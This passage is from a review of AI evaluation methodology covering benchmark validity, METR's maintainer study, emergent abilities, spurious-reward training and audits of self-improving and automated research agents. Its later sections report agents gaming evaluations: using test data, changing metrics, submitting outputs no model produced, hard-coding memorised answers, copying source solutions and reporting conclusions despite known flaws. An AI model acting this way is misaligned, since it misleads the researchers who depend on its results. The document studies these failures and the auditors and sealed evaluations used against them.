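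Such a method can only find abilities that the chosen tests and models reveal. Ai2 used ten benchmarks from a safety collection and six of general reasoning, so it is not surprising that it found two dimensions along the same lines. The method also doesn't label the dimensions it finds. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that a single dimension can't account for models' results on HarmBench, but its exploratory analysis could not identify what the additional dimensions represent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* argues more generally that no purely statistical procedure can establish what a benchmark measures.

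A factor can also partly reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed public results on 19 tasks from a reasoning benchmark. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Model size alone explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the agreement between tasks remained.

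Kearns proposes a model that includes size explicitly and allows for scores flattening out near their minimum and maximum. In this model, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. A version that allowed for the flattening but left out size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so allowing for the flattening seems to have broken up the dominant factor. All three new factors still correlated with size. The full model also had a lower average error than an earlier method when predicting scores on held-out tasks (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

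These models are most useful as a warning to a team deciding whether to keep a change. If ten benchmarks mostly measure one general factor, their agreement provides much less evidence than agreement among ten independent benchmarks would.

### Would maintainers accept the work?

Agreement between benchmarks does not show that any of them predicts success outside benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues, for example, checked their estimates of models' ability as agents against four held-out benchmarks, but say that such a check is not evidence of validity in deployment.

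METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares benchmark results with maintainers' judgements about which pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, a project should accept. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

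The maintainers reviewed every AI patch that passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, after checking 27 tasks and finding only one where valid work had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. The projects had accepted all of these at the time, but the maintainers approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%.

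On average, this adjusted score was 24.2 points lower than the automated test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Roughly 57% of the AI patches passed the tests, and the maintainers would have accepted roughly 22%, or about a third after the adjustment.

The adjustment is based on 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from this small sample. The true approval rate for human patches could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points. Even a 17-point gap is large compared with the gains that researchers look for in most ablation studies.

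Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests should ideally have caught. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to measure. Only the first group is evidence against SWE-bench Verified as a test of fixing bugs, but both are reasons not to treat its score as the share of work a project could use.

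The study also compares successive models, which is closer to what an ablation does. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 against 51), but METR found minimal improvement in how many patches the maintainers would accept, because many of the extra passes had poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed on only three more tasks than Claude 4 Opus, and its improvement was mostly in code quality. A team looking only at test results would have overvalued the first upgrade and undervalued the second, although these are small numbers from 95 tasks.

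METR also estimated that maintainers' approval had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. It treats this as weak evidence because the standard error was 5.5 points. Counting only models that were the best available when released reduced the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The reviews were not fully realistic, because the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and may have recognised old human patches. The AI models had a single attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of producing acceptable patches. The newest model tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now more than a year old.

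METR had earlier found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used the AI tools of early 2025, when the best models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. METR considers this result slightly less surprising now that maintainers have rejected so many patches that passed the benchmark's tests. But helping a developer is a different task from fixing an issue alone, and a single comparison can't establish how developers' speed changes as benchmark scores rise. Establishing that would require measuring both benchmark scores and developers' speed for several models.

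### From correlations to gains

A strong correlation between benchmark scores and outcomes across models may not hold when one model is changed. Larger models usually know more history and are better at maths, so scores in the two subjects rise together, but training one model on history books may not improve its maths. Using a benchmark in an ablation requires evidence that changes which raise its score also raise the outcome, which a correlation across models can't provide.

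Optimisation can also break an existing correlation. Before a team starts tuning, models that do well on a geometry benchmark may also be better at reading diagrams. But in the training runs by Ye and colleagues, described earlier, the geometry score more than doubled while success at reading coordinates from a graph fell. A correlation measured before tuning would not have predicted that fall, so the team has to repeat the comparison on the tuned system.

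Campbell and Fiske's table can help here if a team fills it with gains instead of correlations. In the invented example, change A improved the model's reasoning and change B taught it the answer format that the strict program accepts. With two more tests, the results might look like this:

| | Maths, strict program | Maths, multiple choice | History, strict program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | +2 | +2 | 0 |
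| Change B | +8 | 0 | +8 |

A's gain appears on other tests of the same subject, while B's appears on tests that use the same grading program. The extra tests need to be precise enough to detect a two-point gain, and they help only if their methods differ. If two tests have different questions but the same AI judge, a change that suits that judge would raise scores on both.

Measures of real outcomes have artefacts too. Maintainers who reviewed patches for METR rejected nearly a third of the human-written ones that their projects had previously accepted, and METR expects that review standards may change as AI agents write and review more code. Approval also depends on what reviewers notice, so a team that optimised its system for approval could end up with tidy-looking patches whose faults are harder to spot.

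## Findings that changed when the measurement was repaired

Measurement faults have influenced whole lines of AI research. For three findings, researchers later repaired the measurement and re-examined the results, which shows how much of each finding depended on the fault. The findings were sudden jumps in ability as language models grow, reasoning gains from random rewards, and large gains by AI agents that rewrite their own instructions.

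### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities in language models, such as multi-step reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their criterion as performance that is random until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above random. If abilities really appear this way, tests on small models can't show whether larger ones will have them.

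Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest version of the argument. Suppose a model's underlying skill *z* rises steadily with its size *s*, and the benchmark awards a point only when the skill passes a threshold τ:

*z* = *a* log *s* + *b*

score = 1 if *z* > τ, otherwise 0

The score jumps from 0 to 1 although nothing about the skill is sudden.

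Exact-match scoring of long answers has a similar effect. If a model has an independent 50% chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit sum right, it gets the whole sum right 0.1% of the time. At 70% per digit, it gets the whole sum right 2.8% of the time, and at 90%, 35% of the time. On a test of 100 sums, the model with 50% accuracy per digit would usually score zero and seem to have no ability.

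Schaeffer and colleagues repaired the measurement by plotting the same kind of results with continuous metrics, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found mostly smooth curves across model families but accepted that some real jumps might exist.

Exact match is still a reasonable metric after the repair. Someone who needs the right sum has little use for nine correct digits out of ten, so a model's usefulness can jump while its skill rises smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what a metric shows about mastery of the task. But the smooth curves undermine the inference that something changed abruptly inside the model and that nobody could have predicted it.

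Several papers have defended at least some of the jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks where performance still jumps whatever the metric. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the total rise by the median step between models. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence, even though performance rises 70 points between the last two models.

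*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the metric explanation on two multiple-choice exams, using versions of models saved during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only after the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. This is good evidence that a continuous metric doesn't always remove the jump. But prediction error falls smoothly with scale, so researchers could still use the threshold to forecast roughly when an ability will appear. The threshold could also partly reflect when models learn how multiple-choice questions work.

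Experiments on small models support the defence too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models from different random seeds to do addition and scored each on a continuous measure, its error on the worst part of the answer. The scores still fell into separate clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together.

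As of late 2026, surveys still describe the suddenness as contested. Much of the work since 2022 has tried to explain the jumps, and some of it attributes them to causes other than scale or metrics. Lu and colleagues, for example, concluded that the supposed abilities come from a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* sets a higher standard than the original graphs met. It considers a claim of emergence stronger if the claim survives changes of metric, prompt and question subset, and if someone can identify a mechanism.

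### Better reasoning from random rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported that this training seemed to work even when the rewards contained no information about the answer. The experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model popular with researchers, which scored 49.4% before training on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

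| What the program rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Attempts chosen at random, half of them | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The random reward is a negative control for the whole experiment. Anyone who reported a 20-point gain from a new reward on this model and benchmark now had to explain why the random reward did as well.

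Shao and colleagues themselves warned against relying on one family of models. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and made some of them worse. Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the effect disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest written after all the models in the study were released. Training on correct answers had a clear advantage on that contest, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

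By then, many other surprising results rested on Qwen models. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists claims that training on a single example can match training on a whole dataset, and that training only on wrong answers can match much more sophisticated methods. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods, one that trains on a single example and one that rewards agreement with the majority answer, on ten models. Both methods consistently improved the Qwen models but often did not improve the others.

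### The untrained model's score was too low

The starting score of 49.4% is part of the explanation. The untrained model did much better with most of the prompts that Shao and colleagues tested. A paragraph of "lorem ipsum", meaningless Latin placeholder text, raised its score to 68.8%, only two points below the 70.8% it reached after training on random rewards.

The next table recalculates the gains from three of these starting scores, assuming that the trained models' scores stay at 70.8% and 78.5%.

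| Prompt for the untrained model | Starting score | Gain, random rewards | Gain, correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| From another research project (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 63.2% | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 2.0 | 9.7 |

Random rewards seem to achieve 74% as much as correct ones with the default prompt, 50% with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, and 21% with the placeholder text. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the extra problems the model solves when only the prompt changes are ones it could already solve before training.

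Holding the final scores fixed is a simplification, since a better prompt might also help a trained model. Shao and colleagues found that models trained with the default and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended at similar scores, which supports the second row. The third row is weaker evidence, because other random text didn't always help and the placeholder paragraph may have been a lucky choice. With the placeholder text, accuracy rose by 19.4 points, but the share of answers that the grading program could read rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%, so better formatting explains only some of the difference.

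Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for the same fault in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developer's own figures or with standardised evaluations. In most of the papers the untrained model's score was too low, and in several the trained model's reported score was below what the untrained model achieved when others tested it properly. They suspected that the low scores came from poor prompts, unsuitable sampling settings, and grading programs that couldn't read some answers.

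Their audit compares published numbers and doesn't retest the trained models. It therefore can't rule out that a better test would have raised the scores before and after training by the same amount, leaving the gain intact. Some of the official figures also came from prompts with worked examples, which the papers hadn't used. The audit shows that the reported gains are poor evidence of better reasoning, but it doesn't show that the methods don't work. It recommends that researchers publish their trained models and individual answers, so that others can measure performance before and after training in the same way.

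*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), published two months before the random-reward paper, retested recent reasoning models with the same software, hardware and settings. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8. The improvements reported for several small models fell entirely within the chance variation in their common starting model's scores. Reinforcement learning did improve the Qwen2.5-Math base models, but they still often scored below versions trained on worked solutions.

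### Memory, habits and a biased algorithm

A better baseline shows that the model could already solve many of the problems, but it doesn't show how. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected contamination, so they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, which postdate Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

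They then repeated the training on new arithmetic problems that a program generated from random numbers. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable improvements, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

The word-for-word completions are strong evidence that the model had seen MATH-500. The second experiment is weaker evidence that memory caused the gains, because the long calculations were a different kind of task from competition problems, as well as being new to the model. Few of the habits that help with a geometry problem would help with a string of fractions. The researchers also had to replace the right-or-wrong reward with one that gave partial credit for close answers.

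Shao and colleagues instead emphasise the model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B included code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run it. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Telling the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, so the habit seems to help. Simple recall can't explain every success. The model wrongly converted 999 to base six in a MATH-500 problem, but answered correctly when the researchers changed the number to 1,000.

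Clipping is a likely reason that random rewards could change the model in a consistent direction, which neither memory nor habit explains. Clipping is a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far each update can move a probability, here to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Wu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a word with a probability of 0.85, which has a lower limit of 0.68 and an upper limit of 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit takes effect, and over many random updates the word tends to become more likely. The bias is much smaller for a word with a probability of 0.5, because its limits of 0.4 and 0.6 can both take effect. The algorithm therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

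Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced this bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. The algorithm came to favour whichever action was more likely at the start, while a simpler algorithm did not. When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping, random rewards no longer helped on average, although individual runs varied widely and some still improved a lot.

There is still no agreed explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that random rewards can help even without contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, summarises that paper's case that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything and that models outside the Qwen family sometimes improve too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo model on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. One version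 gained more on average, so the outcome can't depend only on which correct answers happened to get a reward.

In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract. The first version reported "significant performance gains" from spurious rewards. The new one adds that, with Qwen models, random rewards can produce large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### One sentence in place of an evolved agent

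Some of the gains reported for agents that improve their own instructions are much larger than luck could produce in most experiments. For example, the reported gains for the SkillOpt-Lite method were 36 to 45 points on SpreadsheetBench. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng and colleagues used three models to audit the largest gains on 12 benchmarks.

They began with a single-rule test. Such methods can produce many paragraphs of instructions, and the test checks whether one sentence could account for most of the gain.

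1. A language model reads the improved instructions and flags every line that might explain the higher score.
2. A researcher checks the flagged lines against the benchmark's scoring and writes the most important one as a single rule.
3. The researcher adds this rule to the original instructions, changes nothing else, and runs the benchmark.
4. The rule's gain, divided by the full gain, gives the share that the rule recovers.

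Zeng and colleagues fixed each rule before running the test and didn't revise it afterwards. On SpreadsheetBench, the rule was to write computed values into the cells instead of formulas. With the original instructions, GPT-5.4 nano scored 33.5%. The evolved instructions raised this to 64.6% and the single rule to 62.5%, so the rule recovered 29.0 of 31.1 points, or 93%. Across the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain of more than three points, the median share recovered was 90%.

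The rule worked because the scoring program read spreadsheets without recalculating them, so every formula counted as an empty cell. Zeng and colleagues fixed this by recalculating each file first, as the benchmark's official version does. For other benchmarks, they accepted equivalent answers written differently or dropped questions that gave away the answer. They then rescored the same agents. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, with gains in points.

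| Benchmark | Fault in the scoring | Reported gain | Gain from one rule | Gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Formulas count as empty | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Only a bare whole number counts | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
| OfficeQA | The instruction to give a bare value is missing | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One option is right whenever it appears | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
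| HotpotQA | Correct answers in other words fail | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |
| PUPA | None found | 10.7 | 11.6 | Not applicable |

Over all the repaired benchmarks, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

The PUPA result shows why the audit needed to examine the scoring as well as run the single-rule test. PUPA tests whether an agent protects users' private details when it sends requests to an outside system. A rule telling the agent to replace those details with general descriptions recovered the entire gain, but the benchmark is supposed to reward following that rule. The single-rule test shows that a gain has a simple cause, but only examining the scoring can show whether that cause is an artefact.

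The test can also miss a shortcut. On LiveMathematicianBench, some questions include the option that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proven. This option was correct in all 85 questions that included it, so choosing it every time would score 43% on the test set without any mathematics. The single rule was to choose this option, but Luna did so in only 27% of cases. The evolved instructions repeated the advice and gave a reason for it, and Luna followed them in 92%.

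On HotpotQA, faulty scoring hid a real improvement. The evolved instructions made the agent better at finding the relevant articles, and this gain remained after the scoring was repaired. Under the original scoring, however, a single sentence about giving short answers outperformed the evolved instructions by 5.9 points, so a team that kept whatever scored highest would have kept that sentence instead.

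Zeng and colleagues reran the methods using the repaired scoring from the start. Methods that rewrite prompts or notes gained at most 1.9 points on OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, except for one gain of 5.8. Methods that change the agent's software gained more on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, where two of them added 16 to 32 points for two of the models. The original agent remembered only its last two steps, and one run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. Much of the apparent progress came from a weak starting point, as in the random-reward experiments.

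The repaired results also call for some caution, because two language models judged whether differently worded answers were equivalent, and both were among the three models in the audit. Zeng and colleagues tested the nine benchmarks outside their own experiments with instructions that other teams had developed for other models, so the gains there were usually smaller than the published ones even before the repair. Neither problem is likely to explain a fall as large as the one on SpreadsheetBench, where the repair only recalculates formulas.

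### Which early checks would have helped

Most of these faults would have shown up in checks that cost far less than the research that depended on them.

| Finding | Early check | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden abilities | Plot a continuous metric beside exact match | Almost none if the team saved the probabilities |
| Gains from random rewards | Try several prompts on the untrained model | 500 answers per prompt, and no training |
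| | Test on problems newer than the model | A few hundred answers, if such problems exist |
| | Repeat the training on another model family | At least one more training run |
| Gains from evolved instructions | Submit correct answers in several forms | A few files per benchmark |
| | Count how often each kind of option is correct | None beyond reading the answer key |

A positive control would have been enough to expose several of the faults in the agent benchmarks. The SpreadsheetBench scoring program would have marked a single spreadsheet with a correct formula as wrong, and the AIME parser would have rejected a correct answer in ordinary mathematical notation. The single-rule test takes more computation, about 4,500 attempts per model on SpreadsheetBench (281 tasks with 16 attempts each), and a team can run it only after it has a gain to explain. It is most useful when a gain is unexpectedly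 large and nobody has identified its cause.

The other two findings needed more than a repaired scoring program. A continuous metric would have removed many of the sudden jumps, but researchers still disagree about the rest. Trying more prompts would have shown that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was better than its starting score suggested, but not whether it had memorized the problems or could solve them. Newer contest problems help to distinguish the two, but AIME 2025 has only 30, too few to measure a small gain. Training a second model family is expensive, but it gave the clearest warning of all these checks.

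Picking the right check is easier once someone has found the fault. A team starting a new project would have to run many checks that find nothing, and the table does not include the effort those take.

These cases also can't show how common such faults are. Zeng and colleagues chose the largest reported gains and still found no scoring shortcut in four of their 12 benchmarks. Chandak and colleagues chose papers that had attracted attention, some for surprising results. Researchers have less reason to recheck an ordinary result, or to publish a repair that changes nothing. Estimating the rate would require drawing papers at random and remeasuring each gain, which is often impossible because the original team never released the trained model or its answers.

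## Automated research agents optimising flawed scores

AI agents now run many machine learning experiments on their own, keeping only the changes that raise a score. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised this loop under the name autoresearch. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) points out that the score can't show which line of research is worth pursuing, so without outside direction these loops tend to end up making small refinements to the best version so far.

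### Many trials and little doubt

A flawed score can do more damage in such a loop than in a project run by people, because an agent tries more changes and nobody looks at each one. More trials also make the winner's curse worse. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes the same risk in tests that compare two versions of a product. Analysts' time used to limit the number of comparisons, but with an agent each additional one takes little extra work. The team now audits finished sessions for signs that someone searched through measures or time periods until a result looked significant.

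Reading the final report is a weak defence. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different beliefs explored different ways of analysing data, and many of their reports passed methodological review. Selection by score can also affect what an agent proposes. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes agents whose ideas narrow to the kinds of edit that reliably raise the score, even when the system hasn't improved.

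*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a critical flaw in its own work but reported its conclusion unrevised. In 68.1%, it replaced the measure that the task required with one it could do well on. Seventy of the tasks had no explicit metric, so agents often had to choose one themselves.

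Another AI agent made these judgements from the complete record of each run. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, its agreement with them was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the group of failures that includes the 82.5% figure, because human experts also found those failures harder to judge.

### Agent4Sci before and after repair

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, built Agent4Sci to test whether agents can improve on the best published models for scientific problems. In a pilot, they gave an agent 12 tasks from five published benchmarks, with the original papers, code and data. The agent gamed the evaluation severely on five of the 12 tasks. Its methods included reporting results for only a favourable part of the test set, using test data to make decisions, changing the metric, and submitting outputs that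 no model had produced.

Twelve tasks are too few to estimate a rate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. Zhong and colleagues point out that gaming doesn't require bad intent. Many research repositories lack a clear definition of the metric, a fixed data split or a complete evaluation script, so the agent has to decide how to measure its results.

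Some of the faults existed before any agent was involved. The original procedure for CarbonGlobe, a benchmark of forest carbon forecasts, used the test set to choose which version of a model to keep. When the researchers used separate data for this choice, the baseline's error rose from 0.571 to 0.604, although training on 10% less data may explain part of the rise.

They repaired the evaluation in four steps:

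1. They reproduced each published baseline, and two reviewers checked the result.
2. They fixed the division of the data and put the test set in a separate environment that the research agent couldn't reach.
3. A second agent ran the finished model on the test set with a standard scoring program.
4. A third agent read the transcript and files, looking for gaming.

The full testbed has 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks. Four agents each had eight processors and 12 hours per run. The auditors flagged no run, and at least one agent beat the reproduced baseline on every benchmark.

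| Agent | Average improvement | Benchmarks improved, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 14 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.4% | 16 |

Taking the best of four agents on each benchmark tends to overstate the gain, an effect known as the winner's curse. On three benchmarks the best gain was 1.1% to 1.5%, which could be luck. The large gains are less likely to be luck. On Mars-Bench, which uses images of Mars, four runs of Claude Opus improved the score by 44% to 48%, mainly by switching to a stronger existing model. Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the gains to this kind of routine engineering rather than new scientific ideas.

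The clean audit is good evidence that obvious cheating had stopped. Auditors from three model families agreed on all 40 runs they re-examined, and each caught all five gamed runs from the pilot. But an auditor that missed 45% of gamed runs would still catch all five about 5% of the time, and subtler gaming would be harder to spot. The benchmarks were also unusually suitable for sealing, since only ten of 497 papers from one conference track passed the selection.

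In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) measured how keeping the evaluation out of an agent's control affects the search itself. They had an agent train models for 30 past data-science competitions. In one version, the agent divided the data as it liked and reported its own scores. In the other, the researchers fixed the division, hid the answers, scored every attempt outside the agent's environment and kept separate data for choosing the best attempt.

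| Average percentile among the human entrants | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports its own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The paper's text gives slightly smaller benefits than this table implies, at 13.0 and 18.4 points. Earlier researchers had blamed overfitting when agents' results got worse in long runs. With a fixed evaluation, the results kept improving, even when Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the winner on the same data that had guided the search. They concluded that lucky data splits and other noise had misled the earlier agents. The hidden evaluation therefore helped even when the agents were not cheating.

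### The same agents with an open and a closed metric

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) compared two agents, Claude Code and Codex, on a problem from their own product. The agents had to write a program that recognises which verses of the Quran someone has recited, using an automatic transcript that contains errors. The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments.

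In the open version, the agents could see all 258 recordings used for scoring, and the report on each failure included the expected answer. For the closed version, the researchers held back 107 recordings, removed the expected answers from the reports, told the agents about the hidden test, and isolated each run from the others.

| Average of three runs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Open metric, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
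| Closed metric, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Closed metric, hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The same, without the error for non-recitations | 0.121 | 0.085 |

On the open metric, Codex seemed more than ten times better than Claude. But its programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse identifiers, most of which were memorised answers to particular recordings, while Claude's contained none. The instructions did not prohibit memorisation, but Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and explicitly refused to add special cases.

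With the closed metric, the memorised answers disappeared from Codex's programs. Codex still did better on the visible recordings but had the worse average on the hidden ones. The hidden set had only two recordings that were not recitations, and the reversal comes from one Codex program mistakenly accepting one of them, which worsened its score by 0.5. Without that part of the score, Codex was ahead. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected Codex's solutions to transfer badly and report this result as a surprise.

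Because the researchers made four changes at once, the experiment doesn't show which of them stopped the memorisation. It also covers only one task, with three runs per agent. Its strongest evidence is the content of the finished programs, which anyone can count without relying on an AI judge.

Instructions alone did not keep the agents isolated. One agent read a competing agent's unfinished solution through shared project history, and others saved notes for future runs. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs from the closed experiment and repeated them in fresh environments.

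Agents sometimes question the data they receive. Both agents independently flagged the same recording as probably mislabelled and declined to fit it, and a person confirmed the error. The best program replaced the company's hand-built one. Its hidden-test score was about ten times better (0.079 against 0.760), but most of that difference again comes from one recording that is not a recitation. Without that recording, the old program scores 0.26, so the improvement is roughly threefold.

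### An audit of 2,385 agent traces

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 traces (records of an agent's messages, actions and results during a run) from 15 agent benchmarks. They looked for cases where the benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the resulting score overstates the target capability. An exposed answer therefore doesn't invalidate a run by itself.

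| Case | Shortcut exposed | Agent used it | Score misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never opens an answer file within its reach | Yes | No | No |
| The agent reads the file, but its submission doesn't depend on it | Yes | No | No |
| The agent copies the answer and gets credit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The grading program accepts an invalid submission | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row needs no strategy from the agent, as with the do-nothing agents that passed some customer-service tasks.

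An AI judge searched the trace, the submission and the grading record for evidence of each link. It found a misleading score in 431 traces, or 18%. Of these, 331 came from Frontier Science, a set of research problems on which agents often found the source paper and copied its solution. Across the other benchmarks, 5% of traces had a misleading score.

These shares depend heavily on which traces the researchers chose. The 67% figure for Frontier Science covers only runs that passed, and about half of the 960 runs had failed. For five other benchmarks, the researchers had preselected suspicious traces, so those rates are poor estimates for the benchmarks as a whole.

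A rate of zero misleading scores doesn't prove that a benchmark is safe. None of the 139 audited traces from MLS-Bench Lite had a misleading score, but the researchers built test cases on MLS-Bench tasks that exposed shortcuts of a kind the agents in those runs hadn't exploited. In one test case, regularities in the generated data revealed much of the answer, and using them raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639.

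Shao and colleagues measure the inflation by comparing scores with and without the shortcut:

*G* = score with the shortcut − score without it

On a scale from 0 to 1, *G* ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 in the five cases with a suitable comparison. The test case just described gives 0.639 − 0.018 = 0.621. The largest value came from a grading program that gave full marks to an empty submission. The smallest came from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403. Runs that found the paper might have done better anyway, so blocking access to it could lower the score by less than 0.447.

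These values measure how much a shortcut can matter once an agent uses it. A benchmark's overall inflation also depends on how often that happens:

average inflation = share of runs that use a shortcut × average *G* in those runs

If 10% of runs use a shortcut that adds 50 points on a 100-point scale, the average score is 5 points too high. A change that makes the agent search more widely might raise that share to 20%. The average would then rise by another 5 points, and in an ablation study the change would appear to have improved the agent's ability.

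Traces can show whether an agent worked out a solution or copied it, which a final score can't. But the AI judge makes mistakes: on 53 traces that people had also labelled, it caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of 12 honest solutions. Because copying was common in that sample, 94% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates on a benchmark where only 5% of runs copied, about four in five flags would be wrong. The false-alarm rate must be much lower on some benchmarks, since the judge flagged none of 820 traces from five of the test suites. People would still need to check a sample of flags on each new benchmark.

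### Metric fixation in a production system

An agent can follow every rule and still optimise the wrong thing. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe 12 weeks of automated research on Amazon's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments. One of their two systems sorted books into broad groups, then into smaller groups within them. The agent tried to maximise coherence:

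coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarity of books in the same group at each level, from broad to narrow. Small groups tend to score well. For example, a novel and its sequel are very similar, so a group containing only those two scores highly. The agent raised the score by making the groups smaller and smaller, until those at the deepest levels held single books and were useless for browsing. It could see the scoring program's results but couldn't change the program, and this protection against tampering didn't prevent the problem.

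The researchers call this metric fixation, meaning that the agent optimises a measure without checking whether it is the right one. They limited the number of levels, added measures of genre consistency and group size, and explained in the instructions why each mattered. This reduced the problem, but none of the 15 runs met the targets for coherence, genre consistency and group size at once. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the targets conflict and designed a fix outside the model. The failures alone don't prove that the targets conflict, because the agent still had a single measure to maximise and sometimes repeated experiments that had already failed.

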